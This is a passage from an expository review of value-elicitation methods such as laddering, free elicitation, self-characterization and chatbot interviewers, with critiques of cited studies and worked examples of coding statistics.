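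Hard laddering is cheaper and easier to repeat across countries. For *Motivations and Barriers for Sheep and Goat Meat Consumption in Europe*, Mandolesi, Naspetti and colleagues (2020) collected 226 usable questionnaires in seven countries. They chose a written form partly because it was hard to find trained interviewers in every country, and partly because they assumed people do not think very deeply about buying meat. Each person named attributes, then answered repeated "why" questions about the main three. People who ate the meat linked its taste and natural production to health and enjoyment of life, while many who avoided it reported disgust.

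Either an interview or a written form could produce more abstract answers. People may feel prompted to write something grand in an empty box at the top of a form, but people writing alone may also stop early, where an interviewer would have kept asking. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to an interview or a form on the same topic, and have coders judge how abstract the answers are without knowing which format they came from. Comparing published maps would not answer the question, because the studies also differ in topic, coding and cut-off.

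The *abstractness index* that Mandolesi and colleagues report also can't test whether later answers in a ladder are more abstract. It is the share of a category's links in which the category is the end rather than the means, so a category scores high by coming late in people's ladders.

Studies using the two approaches have also reached different conclusions about whether people's reasons form a hierarchy. *A hard look at hard laddering* (Phillips and Reynolds, 2009) examined whether this is because some hard-laddering studies broke the method's basic assumptions. Reynolds helped create the standard interview, so he has a stake in the answer, but the concern is reasonable because ticking a link that a researcher has printed on a form is a different task from thinking of a reason.

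### Does asking "why" make the answer abstract?

A "why" question restricts what can count as an answer. When an interviewer asks Tomas why short replies matter, he has to name something that shortness is good for, since "because they have few words" would hardly answer the question. Such purposes are usually more general than the feature. After four rounds, he is likely to answer with an abstract noun, whatever he cares about.

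The interviewer's training adds to the pressure. Reynolds and Gutman want interviewers to recognize the level of each answer as they hear it and to keep control by limiting the response options. They write that one way people avoid questions on sensitive topics is to give an answer at the same level as their last one or lower. Some people who do this are probably avoiding the question, but others may have run out of reasons, and an interviewer who assumes avoidance will keep pushing them.

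Research on *construal level* gives another reason to be suspicious of laddering. Construal-level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed, holds that people can think about the same activity abstractly, in terms of why they do it, or concretely, in terms of how. Experimenters have some participants answer a series of "why" questions about a goal such as staying healthy, to put them in an abstract frame of mind before another task, and have others answer "how" questions to put them in a concrete one. Laddering interviewers ask much the same series of "why" questions, but treat the abstract answers as findings about the person.

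The answers can still be true. Tomas may have cared about independence for years and only thought of it when asked why. The interviewer asked for an abstract value, so we learn little from Tomas giving one, but his choice of independence over security, family or pride in his work is still evidence about him.

Another objection is that an ordinary ladder can't show whether its answers are in the right order. If Tomas wants control of his day for the sake of independence, the link should run only from control to independence, but nobody asks him whether being independent also helps him control his day. Van Rekom and Wierenga asked about links in both directions. They laddered 20 Dutch students about what they wanted from an employer and selected the 11 concepts that came up most often as ends, such as "feel fine" and "personal development". Then 136 students completed a questionnaire that presented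 all 55 pairs of these concepts each way.

In a true hierarchy, students who accept that A leads to B should tend to reject the reverse. Van Rekom and Wierenga instead found that pairs many students accepted in one direction also tended to get more agreement in the other, with a correlation of 0.28. They also modeled each student's answers separately, allowing for how many links the student accepted overall and how often each concept served as a means or an end. On average, accepting a link multiplied the odds of accepting its reverse by about 3.3. A second study, among employees of a software company, found correlations between 0.26 and 0.43.

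Students varied a lot around these averages. Of those whose answers fit the model, 56% leaned toward two-way links and 36% leaned toward the one-way links that means-end theory predicts. For most individual students, there was too little data to rule out chance.

Two-way links also appear in ordinary laddering studies, although the method makes them hard to find. Van Rekom and Wierenga cite weight-loss research by Pieters and colleagues, in which people said that self-esteem helps their appearance almost as often as they said the reverse. Some of the Ugandan farmers wanted a bigger farm as an end in itself, while others wanted one to earn more money. Such links are sensible, but they mean that the last answer in a ladder need not be the purpose of all the others.

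### Are the highest answers the most important?

If laddering works as Hinkle thought, people should consider the higher constructs more important. The evidence appears to conflict.

*Snakes versus ladders* (Neimeyer, Anderson and Stockton, 2001) used laddering with 103 university students and examined the structure and content of their answers. The students rated their higher constructs as more important than the lower ones from the same ladders. The higher constructs were more often about purpose and meaning, and the lower ones about attitudes and interests. Ladders that began with a more concrete prompt needed more steps to reach these core themes. The students also took longer to express the higher constructs and found them harder to put into words.

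Neimeyer took these results as support for the method, reasoning that core constructs are partly tacit and people need time to find words for them. But a person who is making up a reason also needs time and struggles for words, so the delay does not show whether the student already held the value or formed it on the spot. The importance ratings are weak evidence for a similar reason, since a student who has just explained that A matters because of B would seem inconsistent if she then rated A above B.

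Van Rekom and Wierenga found no such pattern. In their questionnaire, students also rated the importance of the 11 concepts, and the ratings were unrelated to how high each concept stood in the map from the interviews (a correlation of −0.09). "Get far in your career" stood fairly high in the map, but students rated it relatively low. Importance was much more closely related to *centrality*, the number of links a concept has in either direction (a correlation of 0.74).

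The two results could both hold if importance rises over the first few steps of a ladder and then levels off. Van Rekom and Wierenga kept only the concepts that people had most often given as ends, which removed most of the concrete features at the bottom, whereas Neimeyer compared higher constructs with lower ones in full ladders. With only 11 concepts, the correlations are also rough.

If many of Tomas's other ladders also passed through "control of my day", this would make it a better candidate than "independence" for what matters most to him. Van Rekom and Wierenga point out that once a respondent has reached the most central concept, any further "why" leads away from it, and the interview itself increasingly shapes the answers. They still recommend laddering, because it gets people to put into words what they would otherwise take for granted. But they advise researchers with only interview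 data to count how often people give each concept as a reason. In their own 20 interviews, that count correlated at 0.60 with importance, although with so few concepts this could be chance.

### Consistent Laddering

*Conducting Consistent Laddering Interviews Using CLAD* (Korenini, 2012) presents *Consistent Laddering*, an attempt to repair the method, along with a computer program. Korenini objects that ordinary laddering only goes up, so if the initial comparison misses something important, the interviewer never finds out. He writes that this can make it look as if a person thinks driving safely consists only of checking the mirror.

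The interviewer therefore collects ratings during the interview. If Tomas says that short replies matter because they are fast, and names nothing else that makes a reply fast, the replies he rates as short should also be the ones he rates as fast. The program predicts his speed ratings from his ratings on the constructs below speed, weighted by their importance to him, and compares the predictions with the ratings he gives. A large gap suggests that he thinks something else also makes a reply fast, or that he and the interviewer mean different things by "fast". The interviewer can then ladder down to find out which.

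Korenini demonstrates this with a teacher of Slovene who compared four textbooks. Her triads produced four constructs, and each led straight to "an efficient way of learning the language", where she stopped because the value of efficiency seemed self-evident to her. An ordinary interview would have ended there with five constructs. But her ratings did not fit together, so the interviewer laddered down by asking her to be more specific about "efficient". She divided it into learning words, phrases, complex sentences and grammar. From these she could ladder further up, to acting independently and socializing with others. The interview ended with 17 constructs.

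The more concrete question convincingly solved one problem, that "efficient" had been too vague to lead anywhere. But this is a single interview, conducted to illustrate the technique, and an interviewer without the program could also have asked what the teacher meant. More questions will usually produce more constructs, whether people recall them or invent them. The technique also starts by assuming that people are consistent and questions them about apparent exceptions, though Korenini acknowledges that the assumption may be wrong. A person whose values conflict might make them more consistent under this questioning, and the final network would then look more orderly than her thinking was before.

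### An automated interviewer

Laddering takes time and skilled interviewers, so several groups have tried using language models to conduct the interviews. *LadderTeam* (Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell, 2026) presents a system for feedback on software designs. When a user makes a vague comment such as "Something feels off", a human facilitator picks out the phrase that needs explaining. One language model uses a multiple-choice question to settle the topic, then conducts the interview. A second model evaluates each question and answer in the background and can redirect the interviewer if it drifts off topic.

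The system can follow an attribute-consequence-value chain, search for a root cause with repeated "why" questions, or ask what job the user is trying to get done. In the chain version, a "value" is a concrete requirement that developers can build, so an interview about long replies might end at "add a button that shortens the answer" and never reach a personal value such as independence. Human interviewers in Reynolds and Gutman's tradition would start from such an answer and keep asking, so where a ladder ends evidently depends on what the asker accepts as final.

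For the main test, Aithal and colleagues wrote the users' replies in advance. One set of scripts imitated a reluctant user and the other a terse one. The scripted user repeated an unhelpful answer if the interviewer asked a generic question, and gave the next piece of information only if the question built on the user's own words. Four language models each conducted 54 interviews, 216 in total.

The program counted 99.1% of the interviews as reaching a natural end, but only 81.0% reached the final answer in the script: 86.1% with the reluctant user and 75.9% with the terse one. The interviewer typically failed by accepting an intermediate answer as the last one. When asking the terse user repeated "why" questions, two of the models stopped after four turns on average, and each missed the scripted ending in three of nine interviews. A research team that checked only whether interviews were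 completed would not have noticed these failures. Aithal and colleagues also found that GPT-5.5 sometimes got the right answer through repetitive questioning, which a person would tolerate less well than a scripted user.

Because the replies were fixed, every model faced the same user, and the interviewers could be compared fairly. The fixed replies also gave each user one correct final answer before the interview started, which the stored view assumes and the constructed view denies. A model that stops early with a scripted user has therefore missed that answer. Tomas has no script, so a model that stops early with him may have failed to uncover that he values independence, or it may have avoided prompting him to invent that value.

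Before the scripted runs, Aithal and colleagues tried the system on seven simulated personas and one human, and all these sessions ended naturally. These sessions are too little evidence to tell whether people would accept the final answer as their own, give the same answer a week later, or agree with a model's suggestion just to finish. An earlier system, LadderChat, interviewed people about smartwatches.

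## Free-form self-description: values in people's own words

Ines gave short replies at the start of her ladder and mentioned her rule about dogs only in the paragraph she wrote herself. That paragraph is an example of *free elicitation*, in which people name what matters to them without a comparison task or a fixed list. Consumer researchers also use this method to collect product attributes.

### Kelly's character sketch

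Kelly's own free-form method was the *self-characterization*. Winter describes it as a biographical sketch that the client writes about himself, from the viewpoint of someone who knows him intimately and is sympathetic to him.

Kelly probably chose the third person to get a portrait of the whole person rather than a confession or a list of virtues. People writing in the first person for a therapist may want to defend themselves, or to admit their faults before the therapist finds them. A close friend, who knows both the person's faults and what the person was trying to do, has less reason to do either.

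Ines's sketch might read: "Ines hates waiting and assumes her customers do too. She will talk a man out of an expensive palm if his flat is too dark for it. Ever since a customer's dog got sick, she looks up every plant before she calls it safe, even the ones she has sold for years." If the researcher had asked her to list her values, she might have written "honesty, efficiency, safety". That list would be accurate, but most shopkeepers could write the same one. The sketch also shows that she puts honesty above a sale, and why she checks that plants are safe.

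The sketch is limited for a developer because it describes Ines rather than the assistant she wants. She may be blunt with suppliers and still want an assistant that is gentle with customers. The developer could adapt the method by asking her to describe an assistant she would trust, as one of her employees might.

A researcher can also infer Ines's values from ordinary conversation instead of asking her to describe them. When she tells the assistant to cut a reply in half, or asks whether it checked a claim, she reveals something about what she wants without trying to present herself in a certain way. But then the researcher chooses the words for her values and has to decide how to interpret what she never mentioned.

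### What an open answer shows and what it hides

Open answers have three advantages over the formats in the previous sections. People use their own vocabulary, so researchers don't have to guess whether they understood a label on a scale. They can say when a value applies, as Ines does by limiting her rule to claims about dogs. They can also raise topics the researcher did not think of. A grid would have revealed Ines's rule only if it had included a sixth reply about a pet.

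Open answers mostly leave out trade-offs. Ines wrote that the assistant should be honest and keep things short, but an honest answer about the fern might need three qualifications, and she did not specify whether the assistant should include them. The order of her sentences is poor evidence of how she ranks the two values, since people may start with whatever comes to mind first. The developer would learn more about her priorities by asking her to compare a short reply with a fully qualified one than by asking for another paragraph.

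Another problem is that one word can cover several values. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) used language models to label the values in a large sample of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Among the values Claude expressed, "autonomy" could mean a basic individual right, a team's freedom to organize its work, a patient's right to decide within ethical limits, or a learner's growing ability to work alone. Someone who writes only "I value autonomy" could mean any of these, and they call for different behavior from an assistant. For example, respecting a patient's autonomy means giving her the information she asks for, but promoting a learner's autonomy might mean holding back the answer.

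Several words can also stand for roughly one value. The ten most common values that users stated in the same conversations include "clarity" (2.2% of conversations) and "clear communication" (1.4%), as well as "accuracy" (1.4%) and "precision" (1.0%). Merging each pair would change the ranking but might erase a distinction that some users intended. Coders of laddering interviews face the same choice. One remedy is to write a summary and let the person correct it, as some interviewers do when they turn a conversation into a "value card".

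### Asking for an example or for a reason

A researcher who gets a vague answer can ask a follow-up question, which interviewers call a *probe*. Jacobsen, Cox and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of probe in *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys*. They recruited 64 American adults online and assigned 16 to each kind. A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o had three conversations with each person about stress caused by technology: one about their experiences, one about what future technology should do for them, and one about Apple's "do not disturb" feature. The table applies the four probes to Ines's word "honest" and shows how many answers each produced in the experiment.

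| Probe | Follow-up to "The assistant should be honest" | Answers in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Can you describe what was happening when honesty became an issue? | 317 |
| Idiographic | Can you give a recent example? | 228 |
| Clarifying | What does "honest" mean to you? | 338 |
| Explanatory | Why should it be honest? | 404 |

On average, the coders rated answers to requests for an example as more relevant, more specific and clearer than answers to requests for a reason. Jacobsen and colleagues also calculated the amount of information per answer from how rare the words were, and found no significant difference overall. People rated the "why" chatbot 6.3 out of 7 for repetitiveness, against 4.6 for the chatbot that asked what they meant.

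The advantage in specificity comes partly from the scoring. An answer got the top score if it contained specific concepts with detailed examples, which favored people whom the chatbot asked for examples. The scores also apply to single answers, and the "why" group sent almost twice as many as the example group, so its lower average does not show that a whole interview yielded less. One researcher coded most of the answers alone. The paper also contains an error, because its table of average scores puts the "why" group at or near the top, while the statistical comparisons in the text put it at the bottom. The table's rows are probably mislabeled, since the discussion and recommendations agree with those comparisons, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

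The result fits the laddering interview in which a more concrete question helped the teacher of Slovene say what she meant by "efficient", although technology stress is not a value and nobody has to weigh it against anything. An example would probably also tell a developer more about what Ines means by "honest" than a reason would. Her reason might be that customers need to trust her, which would fit almost any meaning of the word.

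Of the 64 people in the experiment, 38 preferred the chatbot with its follow-up questions to an ordinary open question, ten preferred the open question, and the other 16 had no preference. Some of the ten said that an open question let them frame the answer themselves, which is the main reason to use free-form methods.

### Values nobody asked about

Conversations with AI assistants contain a lot of text that people wrote for their own purposes. Huang and colleagues started from 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the response depended more on interpretation than on facts. A language model then listed the values the user had stated and the values Claude had expressed.

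The model found no human value in 54.9% of these conversations. That figure depends heavily on the counting rule. To protect users' privacy, Huang and colleagues counted only values that people stated explicitly. If someone choosing between a resort and a campsite wrote that a reunion should strengthen the family, the model would record "family bonds" but not a concern for relatives with little money, even if the user had brought up the cost. For Claude, the model also counted values that a response implied, and it found none in only 1.4% of conversations. The 54.9% therefore measures how often people leave their values unstated while using an assistant, and values may still matter to them in those conversations.

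When people did state a value, it was often about the task, as one would expect from people who want help with a text or a plan. The most common values were authenticity (3.8% of conversations), efficiency and clarity, and the top ten also included professionalism, directness and simplicity. A developer who knew Ines only from her messages would learn a lot about the length and tone she wants, but would learn the rule about dogs only if a customer asked about a dog.

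Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had a language model infer a full profile of each person's values. For about a month, 20 people chatted with a friendly chatbot called Day, whose instructions did not mention values. Each person sent it an average of 159 messages, on topics from rodeos to doubts about a PhD. They also answered Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, which measures 19 values with three items each. A language model then used each person's chats to predict their answers to the same 57 items, on a scale from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").

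The model matched the person's own answer exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two numbers drawn at random from 1 to 6 are within one point of each other 44% of the time. Some of the figures for individual values are almost meaningless. For freedom of thought, the model came within one point on 74.6% of the answers, but weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalizes large misses more heavily, was 0.01. If nearly everyone says that they value thinking for themselves, a model can score well by guessing "like me" every time, regardless of the individual. Agreement beyond chance was highest for humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41), and close to zero for social stability and protecting one's public image.

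Many of the misses involved values that participants had not discussed. One participant rated a secure and stable country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it a 2 because he had never talked about it. Another rated caring for nature 6, and the model again gave a 2. A third had mentioned a cheap but good kebab, which the model treated as a sign that he did not care about being wealthy. The model had to answer all 57 items, so it gave low scores when evidence was missing. Huang and colleagues avoided this error by leaving a value out unless the person had stated it. The profile would be better if the model could answer "no evidence", even though this would leave gaps.

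Yun and colleagues also showed each participant the two profiles as charts without saying which was which. Fifteen of the 20 thought the chart from the questionnaire represented them better. That is some evidence for the questionnaire, although people may have recognized their earlier answers.

The chats did better when a language model had to speak for the person. The model answered five questions in each participant's name, such as what responsibility the wealthy have to society, using either the chats or only the 19 questionnaire scores. Participants rated how much each answer sounded like them. On three questions that they had written themselves, answers based on chats averaged 4.83 out of 6 and answers based on scores 4.62. On the question about wealth, the scores were very slightly ahead. These differences are small for 20 people, and they reflect style as well as content, because the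 model could copy a person's phrasing only from the chats. Participants' comments are more informative, and show that a questionnaire can capture an abstract value but miss the concrete things a person attaches it to. Several found that the answers based on scores had the right general outlook but lacked nuance, while one woman said that an answer felt personal because it mentioned national parks and her fear of heights.

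### Do people know what they value?

A self-description is of little use if people are wrong about themselves. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often cannot observe what causes their judgments, and offer a plausible explanation instead. Ines might have picked the first of three emails because it came first, noticed afterwards that it was short, and sincerely reported that she values short replies.

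Yun and colleagues saw people doubt their own answers when they compared them with the model's. One woman had rated caring for nature 5, saw that the model had given it a 2, and admitted that she cared a lot but did little about it. A man thought a wish to be rich had come through in his chats, despite how he had described his choice of a PhD. Others realized they had misread a question. One participant hesitated over the item on a "secure and stable" society because agreeing might make her sound like a Republican, so even a carefully tested questionnaire can measure a reaction to its wording.

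None of this shows that the model was right. It gave one participant a 2 for national security and explained that he never thought about the subject. He began to agree after reading this explanation, which was fluent but based on the topic never having come up. His views about his country had not changed. Yun and colleagues regard this as a case of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgment over one's own. A developer who counted his agreement as confirmation would accept a mistaken score as accurate.

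A defender of self-description can reply that people use it both to explain their choices and to set standards. "I chose this email because it was short" is a claim about a cause, and Ines has no special authority about causes. "Never tell a customer that a plant is safe for dogs unless you have checked" is a standard she sets for the assistant, and it remains hers even if she is wrong about where it came from or sometimes breaks it herself. The woman who cared about nature but did little for it may likewise want an assistant that reminds her of it, and her behavior alone would not reveal that.

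This response seems right, but it does not cover predictions. If a developer wants to use Ines's paragraph to predict which replies she will prefer, it matters how well she understands her own judgments, and the developer should test the paragraph on replies she has not seen. If she keeps choosing long replies after writing that she wants short ones, neither her description nor her choices should automatically take precedence. She may have misdescribed herself, or she may have meant short replies to simple questions. The developer would have to show her the conflict and ask her about it, preferably without offering a persuasive explanation.

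### Can the conversation change the answer?

The other objection is that talking to an interviewer may alter the values the interviewer is trying to record. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested something close to this with 200 American adults. In each of three rounds, participants read a real dilemma from somebody seeking advice, wrote their own advice, and answered 19 items from the questionnaire Yun and colleagues used, with no item repeated. One dilemma was whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner preferred to stay.

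The groups differed only in the second round. Before writing their advice, 150 people discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations already in the dilemma. The chatbots were instructed to act as a thinking partner and never recommend anything, and their instructions named no values.

Rahman and colleagues measured *personal focus*, a person's average rating of seven items about their own interests, such as independence, pleasure and success, minus their average rating of ten items about tradition, security and the welfare of others. Compared with people who only read, those who chatted became more personally focused by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. Rating two or three of the seven personal items one point higher would have about the same effect. The shifts were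 between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, which is small to medium and similar to those in earlier experiments that deliberately promoted particular values. Most of the shift came from higher ratings for achievement and power, and people did not report caring much less about others.

The groups no longer differed significantly by the end of the third round, which took about six minutes and involved a new dilemma and no AI. The gaps between them ranged from −0.06 to 0.08 points. But the people who had chatted did not return all the way to their starting scores. Their scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points, while the scores of the people who had only read rose by 0.11, so about a third of the narrowing came from the rise in the comparison group.

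The experiment does not show what caused the shift. Chatting took about four minutes longer than reading, so the extra time to think may have mattered more than what the chatbots wrote. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models lean toward individualist, Western values. That would explain why all three groups moved the same way, but the experiment included no human conversation partner or model with different leanings for comparison. All three dilemmas set personal against social interests, and dilemmas on other subjects might shift other values. People who liked their chatbot more were not detectably more likely to shift, so a developer could not identify the affected answers by asking users how the conversation went.

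These conversations were about strangers' problems, and a questionnaire measured the outcome. A chatbot that interviewed Ines about her own values might influence her more, because the subject is personal, or less, because she has thought about her shop for years. Unlike a rating, a free-form answer can also contain wording picked up from the chat. The advice people wrote after chatting shared more words and ideas with their own conversation than with one that someone else had with the same model about the same dilemma. If Ines wrote her paragraph after such a chat, some of what looked like her own vocabulary could be the chatbot's.

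Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring people's values before the conversation, by a separate method, or again after a delay. All of these take little effort. Ines could write her paragraph before talking to the chatbot, then decide a week later which version she stands by.

The delay also helps with the harder problem of telling changes that are improvements from temporary shifts. One person in the experiment by Jacobsen and colleagues first said they used technology as an escape, and several questions later remarked how hard it was to escape from technology. An interviewer who prevented every change would also prevent such realizations. A value is defined as something that holds across many situations, so one way to tell is to see whether the change lasts. If Ines discovers during a chat that she cares about success more than she thought, but has lost interest by the next morning, the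 chat probably changed her answer only for the moment. If she still says so a week later, and it affects how she runs the nursery, it can count as one of her values even if she first put it into words while talking to a chatbot.

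## Experiments that compare the methods side by side

Ines did her three sessions in a fixed order, so the "why" questions she answered a week earlier may have influenced her paragraph. To isolate the effect of a format, researchers randomly assign people to different formats and ask them all about the same thing.

### Measuring how abstract the answers are

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people give more abstract answers when they write a paragraph than when they compare replies. She recruits 100 people who use the same AI assistant and randomly assigns each to one of the two formats, so that thoughtful or talkative people are unlikely to end up mostly in one group. She could instead give everyone both formats in random order. That would require fewer people, but they might reuse their answers from the first format in the second.

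She then splits what people said into single answers, so that "honest and short" becomes two. Two coders follow written rules to classify each answer as abstract or concrete, without knowing which format it came from. An answer like "short rather than long" would reveal that it came from a comparison, so the researcher can trim it to "short" before the coders see it. She should do this by a fixed rule, because loose paraphrasing can make a concrete answer sound more general than it was.

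The rules also have to cover consequences such as "it lets me clear the inbox", which are neither features nor general ends. If one team counts them as abstract and another as concrete, the two could report different format effects from identical interviews.

### Checking the coders against chance

Suppose the coders have classified 50 answers.

| | Coder B: abstract | Coder B: concrete |
|---|---|---|
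| Coder A: abstract | 20 | 5 |
| Coder A: concrete | 3 | 22 |

The two coders agree on 42 of the 50 answers, or 0.84, but they would agree on some answers even if they labeled at random. Coder A calls 25 answers abstract (0.50) and coder B calls 23 abstract (0.46). If they labeled at random at those rates, both would choose "abstract" with probability 0.50 × 0.46 = 0.23 and both would choose "concrete" with probability 0.50 × 0.54 = 0.27, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.50. Cohen's kappa divides the coders' agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.84 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.68.

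Raw agreement of 84% can be barely better than chance if one category is rare. If both coders called 90% of the answers concrete, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, and kappa would be only 0.11.

Careless coding also tends to hide format effects. Suppose 50% of the answers in the paragraphs and 25% of those in the comparisons really are abstract, but coders misclassify 15% of the abstract answers and 15% of the others. The researcher would then find 50% and 32.5%, a gap of 17.5 points instead of 25. A study with poor agreement between coders may therefore miss a real difference. Good agreement doesn't guarantee accurate coding either, because two coders can consistently apply the same bad rule.

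### Counts and shares

A format can raise the share of abstract answers without drawing people away from concrete ones. Suppose one group gives 12 answers, 6 of them abstract, and a group using another format gives 8, 2 of them abstract. The abstract share is 50% in the first group and 25% in the second, but both groups give six concrete answers. The shares differ because the first format added four abstract answers.

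If both groups had given eight answers, with the same shares, the first would have had four concrete answers and the second six. The percentages alone would not show the difference between this case and the actual one, which would matter a lot to a developer who needs concrete instructions.

Answers from one person also tend to resemble each other, and the researcher has to account for this. If one enthusiast wrote five of the six abstract answers, the result would reflect him more than the format. She can calculate the share of each person's answers that are abstract and then compare the groups, or use a statistical model that allows for the resemblance.

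### Free listing and two kinds of comparison

In an experiment published in 1997, the marketing researchers Steenkamp and Van Trijp compared free elicitation, the repertory grid and *hierarchical dichotomization*, in which a person repeatedly splits a set of things in two. Ines might sort eight of her assistant's drafts into two piles by similarity and explain that the drafts in one pile are short and those in the other are long. She would then split each pile again, perhaps dividing the short drafts by whether they greet the customer by name, and continue until she saw no more differences worth naming.

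In this task, unlike in a grid, she sees all the drafts at once and chooses the first division herself, and her later divisions separate drafts that are already alike. But she still has to look for differences, so this task, like a grid, will rarely bring up a value that all the drafts share.

Free elicitation gave Steenkamp and Van Trijp more attributes than the grid or hierarchical dichotomization, and a higher share of them were abstract. It also took less time per attribute, and people liked it better. The other two methods did not differ significantly on most measures. Yet people mentioned much the same basic categories of attributes in all three formats. Steenkamp and Van Trijp recommended free elicitation unless the researcher needs attributes at a low level of abstraction.

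Comparisons produced a larger share of concrete answers than free elicitation did, a format effect in the direction Ines's answers would suggest. Free elicitation also produced more attributes overall, so its higher share of abstract attributes does not imply that people gave fewer concrete ones.

### Bathroom tissue and paper towels

A later experiment with the same three methods found no such effect. Brandt and Shook (2005), in *Attribute Elicitation*, closely followed the 1997 design but used bathroom tissue and paper towels instead of grocery meats. On five Saturdays they recruited 210 people at a farmers' market in Moscow, Idaho. They randomly assigned 70 people to each method, and about half of each group to each product. Everyone could look at and handle twelve brands, packaged and unpackaged, before answering.

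Two judges who did not know the format sorted the attributes into three classes, and a third judge settled disagreements. *Characteristic attributes* are physical features, *functional benefits* are what the buyer gains from using the product, and *imagery benefits* are the associations of using it, including the impression it gives other people of the buyer. Both kinds of benefit count as abstract in the table.

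| | Free elicitation | Hierarchical dichotomization | Repertory grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom tissue: different attributes | 31 | 25 | 21 |
| Of these, abstract | 11 (35%) | 7 (28%) | 7 (33%) |
| Paper towels: different attributes | 30 | 26 | 26 |
| Of these, abstract | 11 (37%) | 10 (38%) | 8 (31%) |

The differences are small and vary in direction. Brandt and Shook tested them with the chi-square statistic, which measures how far the counts in a table depart from those expected if format made no difference. They report values of 7.21 for tissue and 9.21 for towels, both below the significance threshold of 9.49. These values must be wrong, because the counts in the table give about 0.4 and 0.5. The mistake does not affect the conclusion, since the correct values are even further from significance.

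The more serious problem is that the table counts each attribute once per format, however many people named it. "Soft", which 15 people listed freely for tissue, has the same weight as "store", which one person listed. An abstract attribute named by thirty people in one format and one person in another would count the same in both columns. The test therefore compares the range of attributes people mentioned, and it could miss a large shift in what most people said.

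It would also miss fairly large differences in that range. With only 31 attributes in one column and 21 in another, the two-point gap between free elicitation and the grid for tissue has a margin of error of roughly 26 points.

The coding adds more noise. The two judges agreed on 73% of the attributes, and Brandt and Shook do not report kappa. About 66% of the attributes were coded as characteristics, 14% as functional benefits and 19% as imagery. If both judges used the classes at about those rates, they would have agreed on about half of the attributes by chance, which puts kappa near 0.47. The third judge will have corrected some of the errors, but the rest could still have blurred a real difference between the formats.

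### The same attributes at different rates

Brandt and Shook also counted how many people named each attribute, and these counts differed a good deal between formats. Some of the figures for bathroom tissue are below, as shares of each group.

| | Free elicitation (37 people) | Hierarchical dichotomization (34) | Repertory grid (34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 76% | 18% | 18% |
| Fragrance | 22% | 6% | 0% |
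| Soft | 41% | 56% | 56% |
| Size of roll | 22% | 62% | 71% |
| Texture | 14% | 47% | 35% |
| Decorations or prints | 3% | 24% | 35% |

All of these differences except the one for softness were statistically significant. The formats differed significantly on 7 of 35 attributes for tissue and 6 of 33 for towels, compared with about two for each product expected by chance.

People who compared the products mostly named what they could see and feel on the table, while people who listed attributes freely were more likely to bring up price, which they would have known from shopping. Brandt and Shook suggest that having the products on display made some features stand out, whether or not they were important to the buyer. This applied to all three groups, but people who had to look for similarities and differences may have paid more attention to such features. Someone who notices the printed flowers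 on one brand may mention them without having chosen a brand for its flowers. A researcher who used only free elicitation would probably have dropped decorations from her tissue questionnaire, since just one person mentioned them, but she would have kept them for towels, where they were common in every format.

"Environmentally friendly" is the closest answer to a value in these lists. Across both products, 30% of the people who listed freely named it, compared with 19% of those who split the products into groups and 14% of those who did a grid. This is suggestive, but the difference falls just short of significance, and it is easy to find a pattern among dozens of attributes. Absorbency, which is what paper towels are for, shows a similar tendency. A third of the free listers named it for towels, compared with 11% and 17% in the other two conditions.

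Both patterns fit a distinction marketing researchers make between important attributes and *determinant* ones, which are important and also differ enough between products to affect the choice. Brandt and Shook give the example of facial tissue: buyers may care how many sheets are in a box, but if every brand has the same number, they will choose by something else, such as the box's design. A company that wants to stand out needs to know the determinant attributes, and comparisons are good at finding them. Somebody writing rules for an AI assistant also needs to know the important attributes that never vary, like honesty in the replies about the fern.

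The experiment also did not reproduce the earlier finding that free elicitation yields more answers. Based on the published counts, people gave about four attributes each in every format. As the first table shows, the free elicitation group named more different attributes in total, so its members overlapped less with each other. Free elicitation was also much faster. For tissue, people took an average of 120 seconds to list attributes freely, 235 seconds to do a grid and 320 seconds to split the products into groups. People rated free listing easiest, with a score of 1.6 on a seven-point difficulty scale, compared with 2.1 for the grid and 2.8 for the splitting. On both products, people who listed attributes freely felt freer to express their opinion than people who did a grid.

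### Do the methods converge?

*Convergent validity* is the degree to which different methods meant to measure the same thing give the same result. If a grid and a free list agree, the result is less likely to be just an artifact of either format. But "the same result" can mean several things, so a study can find that two methods agree in one sense but not in another.

The methods in the tissue experiment agreed closely on the loosest test, which is whether the same topics come up at all. Of the 21 attributes from the grids, 19 were also among the 31 from free elicitation. A stricter test is whether the methods agree on which topics are common. For this, Brandt and Shook sorted the attributes into categories of concepts and correlated the counts for each pair of methods. A correlation of 1 would mean that the counts rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated.

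| | Bathroom tissue | Paper towels |
|---|---|---|
| Grid and hierarchical dichotomization | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Free elicitation and hierarchical dichotomization | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Free elicitation and grid | 0.42 | 0.46 |

Brandt and Shook conclude that all three methods showed convergent validity. That is generous, because three of the four correlations involving free elicitation were not significant at the usual 5% level. The two comparison methods agree with each other, but both ask people for differences, so they would share any bias that this request causes. Agreement between the comparison methods and free elicitation matters more, and it was modest.

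The strictest test is whether one person gives the same answers in two formats, but this experiment couldn't test that because each participant used only one. Two groups could each have 40% who mention softness even if half of those people would have left it out under the other method. Agreement between groups may be enough for a company choosing what to print on its packaging, but it is not enough for a developer who wants an assistant to fit Ines in particular.

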